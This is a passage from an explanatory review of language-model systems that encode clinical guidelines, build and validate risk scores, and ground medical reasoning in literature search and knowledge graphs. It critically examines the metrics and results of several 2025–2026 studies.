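The most common error was omission. The model sometimes dropped the word "urgent", or wrote that a patient needed surveillance without naming the disease. The review form described rules with missing information as incomplete but still clinically effective. That seems generous, since "urgent" affects how long a patient with suspected cancer waits for a scan. A reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss these omissions.

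The model also made errors in the order of events. The guideline advises a pancreatic CT scan before doctors drain a blocked bile duct, partly because drainage can make the scan harder to interpret. The model consistently failed to represent drainage as a separate step, so its output didn't show that the scan should come first.

Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written cases based on real patients. On average, 89.4% of the program's recommendations were correct (precision), and it found 76.6% of the guideline's recommendations (recall). In at least seven cases, it left out the further scan or tissue sample that the guideline offers when a CT scan leaves the diagnosis unclear. The researchers attribute most of these errors to the facts the model listed for each patient, rather than to the rules. The cases triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest went untested.

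Another risk is that the program treats any fact missing from its list as false. If a record doesn't mention jaundice, the rule above treats the patient as not having it, although perhaps nobody looked for it. Gupta and colleagues say that clinicians would have to check for such gaps and that the system is not ready for clinical use.

All these results measure how faithfully the program follows the guideline. The clinicians compared the rules with the guideline, and the program's recommendations in the 20 cases were compared with a clinician-checked reading of the same guideline. A perfect score would show that the program follows NICE guidance, but not that the guidance helps patients. That depends on the studies behind the guidance, and a faithful translation keeps any weaknesses in them. Code written from an older version of a guideline can also become outdated, because it does not change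 when NICE revises the guideline. NICE updated its guideline on suspected cancer, one of the study's sources, in 2026.

### Who should apply the rule?

Once a guideline exists as code, either a language model or a conventional program can make the decision. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using a system called MedDEx. The language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed set of values. Ordinary code then works out the cancer stage where necessary and selects the treatment path, and the model writes a plan within the options the code allows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the code. The researchers tested it, reviewed it by hand and froze it before the evaluation.

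Fixed rules clearly helped on the MEGA-CDP benchmark, which asks for a guideline's conclusion. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, MedDEx agreed with the guideline in 96% of cases, compared with 83% when the model made the decision itself. On the multiple-choice benchmark MedGUIDE, the gain was less than one percentage point. MedDEx needed two calls to the model per case there, while a system in which several agents hold a discussion needed about 21 and scored slightly lower.

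A correct staging rule will give the wrong stage if the model misreads the size of the tumour, because code cannot correct the facts it receives. On English-language lung cancer cases, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B found the exact stage 31.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the model alone. Most of the remaining errors probably came from the facts the model had extracted, since the code always gives the same result for the same input.

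The models that read the records had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so current leading models would probably make fewer mistakes. However, the benchmarks measure agreement with guidelines or reference plans. Like the NICE study, they provide evidence of fidelity but little evidence about whether patients benefit.

### Measuring whether a rule predicts correctly

To test validity, researchers apply a rule to patients whose outcomes they know. They usually start with discrimination, which is how well the rule separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The standard measure is the AUROC. If the outcome is death, the AUROC is the probability that the rule gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

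For a rule that only answers yes or no,

AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag.

A rule is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. A rule can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If a score reported twice every patient's true risk, it would rank the patients perfectly, but doctors who relied on its percentages would treat many people unnecessarily.

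Even a rule with fixed sensitivity and specificity gives less reliable warnings where the disease is rare. The probability that a positive result is right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The table applies a rule with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to two groups of 1,000 patients.

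| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 67% | 14% |

A rule that works well in a specialist clinic could mislead a family doctor, whose patients are much less likely to have the disease. Its sensitivity and specificity can also change, for instance because family doctors see milder cases.

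External validation means testing a rule on patients from a place or time not used to build it. Researchers often begin by testing the rule on patients from the original hospital whose data they held back when building it. This check can reveal that a rule fits chance patterns in the data, but not that it depends on how that hospital orders tests, records diagnoses or treats patients, because the held-back patients went there too.

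The word "validation" can cause confusion because, in machine learning, a validation set is data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. A developer may call a rule "validated" because it performed best on such data, even if nobody has tested it at another hospital.

### Letting patient data reject proposals

*AgentScore* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a language model to suggest rules, then uses patient data to accept or reject them. It builds checklists of up to six items, each worth one point, whose points a doctor can add up at the bedside.

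OpenAI's GPT-5 receives a description of the dataset and summary statistics, but no individual records. It proposes small batches of yes-or-no rules, such as whether a patient's heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is at least 1.5. A conventional program tests each rule on patient records and discards it if its AUROC is below 0.60 or if it picks out nearly the same patients as a rule already accepted. A rule that is true of half the patients who die and 30% of those who survive would just pass, because its AUROC is (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.60.

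A second agent can then remove rules that make no medical sense, but can't add or change any. After up to 100 rounds of proposals, a third agent combines accepted rules into a checklist and revises it in response to test results. The data determine which version the system keeps and how many points count as high risk.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-5's proposals the data rejected, but they did compare the full system with a checklist that a model wrote alone, without testing. Across eight hospital prediction tasks, the full system had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the untested checklist. Testing and revision therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement over chance. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3.2 made only a small difference.

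They also used outside patients to test two checklists that predict death. They built the first, for deaths in intensive care, at one hospital and tested it at another. They built the second, for people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, from a British registry and tested it on a Canadian one. The table compares their AUROCs with those of Optimal Checklists, a method that uses no language model.

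| External test | AgentScore | Optimal Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Deaths in cystic fibrosis | 0.601 | 0.454 |

AgentScore did better than the established clinical scores in both tests, but the older checklist method did slightly better than AgentScore in intensive care. In cystic fibrosis, AgentScore's complete checklist had an AUROC of 0.601 in Canada, about what the system requires of a single rule during construction. The existing criteria there are easy to beat, and a checklist with that AUROC would put many patients in the wrong risk group.

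The AUROC in the cystic fibrosis test also doesn't measure a patient's absolute risk. The outcome occurred in 4.9% of the British data and 32.0% of the Canadian data, so "high risk" would mean quite different things in the two datasets. The difference may partly reflect how the researchers defined the outcome. They describe the British checklist as predicting death within one year, but elsewhere give the period as three years. A doctor would need to know which period applies before using the score to discuss a lung transplant.

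This checklist gives one point if a patient's lung function is at or below 50% of the expected value and another if it is at or below 30%. Two points count as high risk, so anyone at or below 30% is high risk regardless of the other items. The checklist therefore largely reproduces a simple threshold doctors already use.

Some of the results on the eight hospital tasks may reflect diagnosis rather than prediction. The checklist for acute kidney injury gives a point for high creatinine, the blood measurement doctors use to diagnose it. For this task, the system could use measurements from up to 245 hours after admission. A checklist that detects an injury after it has happened can have a high AUROC without giving doctors an early warning.

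AgentScore also counts a rule as false if the measurement it needs is missing. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call this conservative, but it lowers the patient's score. A very ill patient could appear to be at low risk because nobody had ordered a blood test.

The researchers describe their checklists as research artifacts that are not intended for clinical use. They asked 18 clinicians whether they would trust a score generated by AI. The average answer was 2.7 on a five-point scale, rising to 4.4 if the score had passed external validation on 50,000 patients. A run costs about $1.12 in model fees, so generating a plausible score is now far cheaper than validating it externally.

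### Letting the model choose the thresholds

In AgentScore, each proposed rule must pass its own test. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's medical knowledge a larger role. Its method starts with a statistical summary of the training data and information from the language model, which is given only a description of the task and the names of the variables. For each variable, the model provides the expected link with the disease, a medical reason, a suggested threshold and a confidence level.

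The model uses both sources to write a first rule as a short computer program. It then receives examples the program got wrong and makes small changes to the thresholds, weights or conditions. After several rounds, the researchers select the version that performed best on a separate set of patients.

This process tests the program's predictions, but not the medical reasons that come with it. Xu and colleagues argue that a poor threshold or an implausible reason will usually show up as errors in the data. This is reasonable for thresholds, but a false reason attached to a useful threshold causes no errors in prediction. The rule would pass, and a reader might take its success as support for the false reason.

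The researchers measured how much each source of information contributed. One task used a private database of critical care patients, and the other predicted depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max. Half the patients in each test set had the outcome, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Information used for the first rule | Critical care, 10 training patients | Critical care, 3,000 | Depression, 10 | Depression, 3,000 |
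|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 57.0% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| Model's medical knowledge | 58.3% | 62.9% | 55.6% | 54.7% |
| Statistics from the data | 57.1% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| Both | 64.1% | 70.5% | 53.3% | 56.1% |

In critical care, the model's knowledge was useful when there were only ten training patients. With 3,000 patients, adding that knowledge to the statistics did not improve accuracy on either task. These results are averages over three runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

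Xu and colleagues emphasise F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and report that their method performed best on the depression task when data were scarce. But a rule that called everyone depressed would score 0.667 on this test set, because half its positive results would be right and it would miss nobody. The method's average score on this task never exceeded 0.623 in the comparison of different numbers of training patients. The best average in a separate comparison of language models, 0.664 with GPT-5.5, was also slightly below 0.667.

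A first draft can be much worse than the final rule. In one critical care example, the first draft flagged about 95% of patients who had the outcome but also about 85% of those who did not. Later versions were more balanced. The choice of language model also affected the result. On the depression task, rules written with GPT-5.5 flagged 90% of people with depression and 81% of people without it, while rules from Gemini 3.1 Pro were more balanced.

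The artificial mix of patients makes the final rules look more useful than they might be in a hospital. With both sources and 3,000 training patients, the critical care rules had an average sensitivity of 78.5% and specificity of 62.5%. About 68% of positive results in the test set were right, but only about 10% would be if 5% of patients had the outcome. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot replace a prospective test at several hospitals. Their method outputs only yes or no, so there are no risk estimates to check for calibration.

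### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had tested it. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It used conventional statistical methods rather than a language model.

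Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but it was 0.63 in this study. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model was also poorly calibrated.

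Each false alert takes time and can make staff more likely to ignore the next one. Doctors also recognise many cases without help. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune its model to their own patients before using it. If so, good results at three health systems did not show that the model was ready for a fourth. A rule written by a language model has the same problem, and a hospital may know even less about it if nobody recorded which patients, if any, it was tested on.

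### Accurate predictions that mislead treatment

External validation can show that a rule predicts well in a new hospital, but not that acting on the prediction will help patients. In a well-known example, a US project in the 1990s tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. From the records, one model learned the surprising rule that patients who also had asthma were less likely to die.

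Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that the pattern was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had learned the combined effect of asthma and intensive care.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die. If doctors send everyone with asthma to intensive care, the records will show that 5% of asthma patients died, compared with 10% of the rest. "Asthma means lower risk" is then an accurate prediction. But if a hospital used it to send asthma patients home, they would lose the intensive care that lowered their risk, and at least 20% of them might die.

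In Pearl's terms, the rule describes an association, while the hospital needs to know the effect of an intervention. Testing the rule elsewhere might not reveal the mistake, because the rule will also pass at hospitals that give asthma patients intensive care.

The project's developers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They had also trained a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided it was too risky to use because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Systems such as AgentScore and Medical Heuristic Learning have an advantage here because their rules are readable, so a doctor could immediately spot a rule like the asthma one.

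In a less obvious case, Caruana and colleagues found that a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly because these patients sought or received care sooner. A language model asked whether such a rule is plausible could easily come up with a biological explanation. Some of AgentScore's items also depend on doctors' decisions. Its checklist for deaths in heart failure gives a point for an emergency or urgent admission, and its checklist for patients who will need drugs to raise their blood pressure gives one for being on a ventilator. These items may predict well while doctors act as they did in the records, but they could become less accurate if the score influences doctors' decisions. Measuring the effect of using a rule requires comparing care with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

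### Rules inferred from a mechanism alone

An agent can also write a rule without any patient data. The earlier example was a rule to replace the HIV drug abacavir if a blood test shows that one of the enzymes that activate it is below a certain level. The mechanism supports the direction of the rule, because less of the enzyme could mean less of the active drug, but it does not supply the threshold. It also does not show that a blood test reflects what happens inside the infected cells, or that other enzymes cannot make up the difference. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the rule may take patients off a drug that was working.

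In the AgentScore experiment that comes closest to measuring such rules, a model wrote checklists without testing them, and the checklists had an average AUROC of 0.59. They predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, for which researchers have published many risk factors. A model would have much less research to draw on for a rule based on a newly proposed mechanism.

A rule based on a well-established mechanism can still perform no better than one that ignores it. Variants of two genes, *CYP2C9* and *VKORC1*, affect how much of the blood thinner warfarin a patient needs. Kimmel and colleagues (2013) randomised 1,015 US patients to a dosing formula that included these variants or one that used only clinical information. Over the first four weeks, patients' blood was in the target range 45.2% of the time with the genetic formula and 45.4% without it. Among Black patients, the genetic formula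 did worse, at 35.2% against 43.5%. One likely reason is that it left out variants more common in people of African ancestry.

A European trial published at the same time reached a different result. Pirmohamed and colleagues (2013) found that genetic dosing increased the time in range from 60.3% to 67.4%. Their trial compared it with a standard starting dose rather than a clinical formula, and nearly all the patients were white. The mechanism was the same in both trials, so the benefit depended on the patients and on what doctors would otherwise have done. The dosing formulas also had more support than a rule an agent infers from a mechanism alone, because they drew on patient data.

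The rule that doctors do use for abacavir, by contrast, began with patient data. Researchers noticed that people with the gene variant HLA-B\*57:01 were much more likely to have a severe reaction, years before anyone could explain why. Mallal and colleagues (2008) then tested screening in 1,956 patients. Of the unscreened patients, 2.7% had a reaction confirmed by a skin test, while none of the screened patients did. Only about 48% of people with the variant would have had a confirmed reaction, so doctors who follow the rule withhold abacavir from many people who could take it safely. They accept this because the reaction can be fatal and other HIV drugs are available.

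## Do literature search and knowledge graphs stop models from inventing mechanisms?

Literature search and knowledge graphs make invented mechanisms rarer and easier to detect, but don't eliminate them. A model can ignore or misread its sources, or combine true links into a false mechanism, and the sources may be incomplete or false.

Without sources, a model has to recall both a mechanism and the papers that support it. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because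 it declined to answer about half the time. It invented the paper in 21.3% of the answers it did give.

The test was hard because, in 50 of the passages, the original published reference was itself invented, so there may have been no real paper that fitted. Still, the results show why developers connect models to search tools and databases.

### How sources constrain an answer

In the simplest form of grounding, a search tool finds passages related to the question. The system adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them, but the software does not enforce that instruction.

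A knowledge graph stores facts in a fixed form, such as "lisinopril – inhibits – ACE". (Lisinopril is a blood-pressure drug, and ACE is an enzyme that helps to raise blood pressure.) A program can therefore check a model's claims against the graph, which is much harder with ordinary text. Developers can also restrict the model to links already in the graph. The model then can't invent a link, but it can still combine real links incorrectly.

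Grounding should help most when a model lacks facts, as in the drug-mechanism tests by Mohan and Karaletsos, where newer models did much better when the prompt supplied the normal mechanism.

### Scoring an answer against a graph

Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026), in *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, built a graph of heart and circulatory disease with 117 entities and 257 claims. Every claim has its own identifier and can link to supporting sources. The answer key for a question is a list of these identifiers, so a program can mark the model's reasoning without interpreting its sentences.

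In their worked example, a 62-year-old with high blood pressure needs a first drug. The model correctly recommends lisinopril. Its explanation is that the drug blocks the production of angiotensin II, a hormone that raises blood pressure, and so reduces heart attacks and similar events. The answer cites a relevant trial, HOPE, but also includes the claim that lisinopril lowers LDL cholesterol, which has no match in the knowledge graph.

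The answer key contains four links: lisinopril acts on ACE, ACE belongs to a hormone system, the drug's effect on that system lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure reduces the risk of cardiovascular events. The program credits the model with three of the four links.

| Measure | What it counts | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of causal links | Share of the stated links that are in the answer key | 3/3 = 1.00 |
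| Recall of causal links | Share of the links in the answer key that the model stated | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Evidence accuracy | Share of the cited sources that support the claims | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Unsupported claim rate | Share of the causal claims that have no match in the retrieved part of the graph | 1/4 = 0.25 |

F1 combines precision and recall as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

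The value here is 0.86. This answer would get full marks on a test that scored only the choice of drug. But the patient's LDL cholesterol is 138 mg/dL, and a doctor who believed the extra claim might see less reason to offer a statin.

The example also shows how much the results depend on scoring details. The model stated the cholesterol claim as a causal link, but the answer key lacks it, so precision should be 3/4. The reported 3/3 makes sense only if the program leaves out claims without an identifier. In that case, precision cannot reveal an invented link, and readers also need the unsupported claim rate. The program also marks the hormone system as missing from the answer, although angiotensin II is part of that system.

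### The cardiovascular pilot

Mumtaz and colleagues tried this scoring on OpenAI's gpt-5.4. They generated 80 scenarios from the graph, ten in each of eight categories, such as drugs that a patient must avoid, misleading associations and questions with too little evidence. The model answered every scenario under four conditions:

- With no graph, it saw only the scenario and the possible treatments.
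- With a plain graph, it also saw what each drug is for, its side effects and the sources, but not the full causal chain.
- With a causal graph, it saw the chain from drug to outcome but little about the sources.
- With the combined graph, it saw the causal chain together with the sources and safety information.

Seven of the 320 runs produced no usable response. The table gives average scores for the other 313, in percent.

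| Measure | No graph | Plain graph | Causal graph | Combined graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment | 94.8 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 88.6 |
| Precision of causal links | not scored | 52.2 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Recall of causal links | 0 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 88.6 |
| Evidence accuracy | not scored | 70.5 | 67.9 | 73.8 |
| Unsupported claims (lower is better) | not scored | 25.9 | 19.2 | 11.4 |

The model chose the right treatment most often when it had no graph. Without a graph, it had no identifiers to cite, so its mechanisms weren't scored. The missing figures and the zero for recall therefore don't mean that its reasoning was wrong. An expert could have read the explanations and judged them.

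The scoring rule explains why grounding appears to worsen performance. In the ten scenarios with too little evidence, gpt-5.4 acknowledged the uncertainty under all four conditions. With any of the graphs, it scored zero for its choice of treatment in every one of these scenarios. Without a graph, it made only four errors overall, so it must have named the treatment in the answer key in at least six of the ten.

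With the combined graph, gpt-5.4's published average was 88.6%, or 70 right answers in the 79 scenarios the program scored. Nine of those scenarios were from the uncertain category, so gpt-5.4 chose the right treatment in all 70 of the others. The combined graph therefore did not make the model worse at choosing a treatment where the evidence was sufficient.

The 11.4% figure for unsupported claims needs the same caution. It also equals nine out of 79, which is what the program would report if it counted everything in the nine uncertain answers as unsupported and nothing in the others. If so, the figure reflects how the program treats an admission of uncertainty and is weak evidence about invented mechanisms. On the same assumption, about 16% of the claims in the other plain-graph answers would still be unsupported.

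Even that difference may not show that the combined graph stopped the model from inventing mechanisms. The program checks each claim against the part of the graph it retrieved for the model. The plain graph leaves out most of the causal chain, so a true statement about how lisinopril works could count as unsupported because it came from the model's memory.

The prompts with the causal and combined graphs contained the exact chain of identifiers that the program later looked for in the answers, and the researchers note that a correct answer could copy it word for word. The high recall therefore mainly shows that gpt-5.4 can find the relevant lines in a prompt. In practice, an agent would have to retrieve the right links from a much larger graph, and some of them might be missing.

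The model was less accurate at citing evidence, even though the prompt listed the sources. Its evidence accuracy with the combined graph was 73.8%, and would be at most 83% without the nine uncertain scenarios. The answer format probably caused some other errors. In two scenarios, the model correctly recommended amlodipine, another blood-pressure drug, but left the contraindications field empty when the answer key expected "pregnancy". Pregnancy ruled out a competing drug, not amlodipine, so the model may have applied a different definition of the field than the program did.

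Mumtaz and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration of their scoring method, not as evidence that one kind of graph is better for patients. The pilot covers one model and one small graph, which two medical annotators reviewed.

### Searching only along recorded links

*LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi, 2026) uses a graph more strictly, by not letting models add links of their own. Its system, TESSERA, searches for chains of recorded links from a drug to a disease. At each step, GPT-4.1 ranks the possible next links and a language model scores the partial chains. TESSERA uses these rankings and scores to decide which chains to extend.

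The researchers tested TESSERA on 15 drug–disease pairs, using a graph assembled from the curated mechanisms in DrugMechDB. Of the connections TESSERA made between entities in a drug's curated mechanism, 99% were also present in that mechanism, though not always by the same route. TESSERA missed about a third of the curated connections. Only 27% of the complete chains the researchers compared matched a curated chain exactly.

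As in other tests against DrugMechDB, an answer that doesn't match the database can still be correct. For benazepril, which lowers blood pressure in the same way as lisinopril, the database describes how the kidneys retain less salt and water, while TESSERA's chain passed through aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. TESSERA scored zero for exact matches on this drug, even though the two accounts describe neighbouring parts of one process.

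A larger weakness is that every drug in the test had a known mechanism against the disease it was paired with, so the test does not show what TESSERA would do with a drug that has no effect. It might well find a chain anyway. The researchers also used a second graph with nearly 30,000 entities and more than 920,000 links. In that graph, 92% of the entities are all connected to one another by some path, so the existence of a path is weak evidence for a mechanism.

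The second graph had no answer key, so language models rated the chains using reference descriptions. Typical ratings for biological plausibility were between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5. The three models gave very similar ratings, but they had also guided the searches, so they may have favored chains that matched their own preferences.

The models' guidance did affect which chains the search accepted. When the researchers gave all the available links equal weight instead of using GPT-4.1's ranking, the search accepted 2.5 times as many chains. About 39% of those consisted only of interactions between proteins, compared with 13% under GPT-4.1's ranking. Such chains explain little about how a drug changes a process in the body.

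### Requiring a source before an answer

Other systems let the model write freely but make it consult sources first. *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* (Ngo and Rahgozar, 2026) describes such an agent, built from GPT-5-mini for researchers who review medical literature. The agent must search a collection of 234 abstracts on exercise and dementia before answering, and its instructions allow a causal link only if a retrieved study supports it. One of its causal chains runs from aerobic exercise to the growth protein BDNF, then to a larger hippocampus and better memory.

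Human assessors gave the agent 95 points out of 100 over ten questions and found no hallucinations. GPT-5-mini alone got 34 points and hallucinated once. The comparison was unfair, however, because GPT-5-mini had no access to the abstracts. One question asked for the sample size in "the 36-week study", which a model could not identify without the abstracts.

A plain search system that drew no causal diagrams scored 94, with answers less than half as long. The gain therefore came almost entirely from access to the abstracts, and the causal diagrams added little that the test could measure. The absence of hallucinations in ten questions is also weak evidence, because an agent that hallucinated in 26% of its answers would still answer all ten without one about 5% of the time.

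DrugGPT, described in *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has had a much larger test. It divides the work among three language models. One identifies what the question requires, another retrieves information drawn from Drugs.com, the UK's National Health Service and the PubMed database, and the third writes an answer and shows the evidence for it. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether two drugs interact, DrugGPT was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4 and 68.1% for Claude 3 Opus.

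Retrieval brought most of the improvement. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, adding the retrieval model raised the score from 55.8% to 82.7%. DrugGPT did less well when it had to name suitable drugs without options to choose from. Only 48.3% of the drugs it listed matched those physicians recommended in real conversations, and it found 35.3% of the physicians' choices. Some of its other suggestions may have been reasonable alternatives.

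Two medical experts also compared 100 sets of discharge instructions without knowing which system had written them. They judged DrugGPT more factual than GPT-4 in 47% of comparisons and GPT-4 more factual in 33%, with the rest tied. The competing models date from 2024 or earlier, so DrugGPT's lead may not hold against current ones. Because Zhou and colleagues scored answers rather than causal chains, their results don't show whether DrugGPT invents fewer mechanisms.

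### Gaps in the graph

In *OA-RAG*, Yang, Chen and Gao (2026) built a system that consults an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms by their logical relations to one another. The ontology may have gaps, so they instruct the model not to treat a claim as false merely because the ontology does not imply it. After answering, the model grades its evidence as "entailed" if the answer follows logically, "supported" if the evidence makes the answer reasonable, and otherwise "related" or "unrelated".

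The researchers had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer questions from medical exams and research abstracts. Of the answers it graded as entailed, 94.9% were correct, compared with 82.1% of those it graded as supported and 72.1% of the rest. A reviewer could use the grades to decide which answers to check first, but the model assigns them itself, and about one in 20 of its "entailed" answers was wrong.

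The ontology hardly changed the overall score on these questions, which was 84.7% without it and 84.9% with it, but it did help in individual cases. In one, a patient developed liver damage after an operation, and the model first attributed the damage to a blood transfusion. It then looked up a form of hepatitis whose entry lists the anaesthetic halothane as the cause, and corrected its answer.

Gaps in knowledge graphs matter most in the search for new treatments. If nobody has published a causal link, no graph contains it, so a search restricted to recorded links cannot propose it, and an automatic check will label it unsupported, just like an invented one. A missing link is a good reason to suspect an error in a claim about an established drug, but if the mechanism is newly proposed, somebody still has to look for evidence or do the experiment.

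### False and retracted papers

A false claim will pass a check against the sources if the sources contain it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed how easily this can happen by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

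By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms matched it. Some of these answers responded to questions that did not name the condition. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the chatbots suggested it only after ruling out other explanations.

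Osmanovic Thunström had planned for the material to reach the models through their training data. But the answers appeared within months, so at least some chatbots probably got the false claim from the posts through web search. A program that checked Gemini's statement about blue light against the preprints would have found that they fully supported it.

Researchers then made the problem worse by citing the preprints, including in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the condition look more credible to the models. The experiment tested chatbots from 2024 and doesn't show how often such contamination happens. The scientific literature also contains false material that nobody planted as a test. Topaz and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which they flagged thousands of suspected fake references in published papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the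 30 references were fabricated.

Retracted papers are a related risk, because their text often remains available after retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers retracted before October 2023. All three models' training data included material from at least nine months after that date. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B described 18% of the papers as retracted, compared with 16% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 12% for DeepSeek R1 70B.

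The models had no internet access, so they could not look up whether a paper had been retracted. An agent with access could, but only if it ran the check, and the text of an abstract often gives no reason to. The models' explanations often stated that there was no sign of a retraction in the title or abstract. When the models did recognise a retraction, the details they gave about it were usually wrong.

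If a system keeps giving a bad answer, its developers can try to find the document that causes it. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, rerun the model with different combinations of the retrieved documents and look for a consistent pattern. In their example, a model recommends calcium supplements for Long COVID, and the reruns show that it suggests an ineffective treatment whenever a particular document is among its three sources.

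With n documents there are 2ⁿ combinations, so three documents give eight and 20 give more than a million. The researchers reduce the work by skipping combinations whose results they can infer. The method also requires the user to specify what counts as a bad answer, in the example by supplying a list of effective treatments. The method can therefore help trace a known error, but it won't reveal that an unfamiliar mechanism is false.

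### Real sources that do not support the claim

Topaz and colleagues checked whether references existed and had correct details, but not whether they supported the text. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in only 54.6% of its responses. One model gave the exact title of a study on the heart and fatty tissue but attached the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics, so a program that checked only whether the number existed would have accepted the reference.

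Retrieval can prevent this kind of error by copying the full reference from the database, but it does not ensure that the agent finds the right evidence or uses it properly. Yang and colleagues found that retrieval was the main difficulty in answering questions about their ontologies. Across their tests, the system retrieved all the necessary evidence for 61.7% of multiple-choice questions but only 23.6% of open questions. When the system had the evidence, it usually cited it.

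By contrast, the protein agent that Feng and colleagues examined failed most often at using evidence it had already found. The type of question may explain the difference. Many ontology questions can be answered by looking up a single recorded relation, while a question about a protein may require several steps of reasoning. A drug mechanism is a chain of causal links, so an agent that builds one can fail in both ways.

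Adding a relevant document to the prompt can also make models less consistent, as it did with GPT-4o and Llama in the HIV study by Prosperi and colleagues.

### Agreement between models

Many agent systems have a second or third model review a proposal. The extra reviewers help only if they don't always miss the same false claims. Suppose that each of three models misses a false claim 20% of the time. All three would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if they always missed the same claims.

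Thelwall's results are closer to the second case. If the three models' errors had been independent, all three would have missed about 98 of the 161 retracted papers, but they all missed 125. GPT OSS, the best of the three, failed to recognise 132 retractions, and the other two models caught only seven of those. Thelwall suggests that the models' training data overlapped, which would give them the same gaps.

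Models can also agree on false alarms. Thelwall used the same models to check published articles for clear errors in their methods. In all eight journals, each model reported errors in most of the articles for which it gave a usable answer. Gemma reported errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. Spot checks showed that some of the supposed errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. A reviewing agent that reports errors in nearly every article is of little use for identifying a false mechanism.

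Nidamarthi and Zhu, in *Agentic Knowledge Computing for Automated Biomarker Validation*, combined three kinds of model to check causal links extracted from 15 papers on ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. A general language model rated each link, a second model compared the link's wording with lists of accepted medical terms, and a third estimated how well the link fit general statements about the disease. The combined score had a precision of 94.6% and a recall of 95.7% against two experts' labels.

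Those figures cover only 183 of the 300 links that the experts labelled. The other 117 were probably ambiguous links that the system flagged for human review. If so, it left the difficult decisions, more than a third of the total, to people. All three scores are also higher for claims that sound like ALS research. A link with a reversed sign contains almost the same words as the correct one, so it could pass all three.

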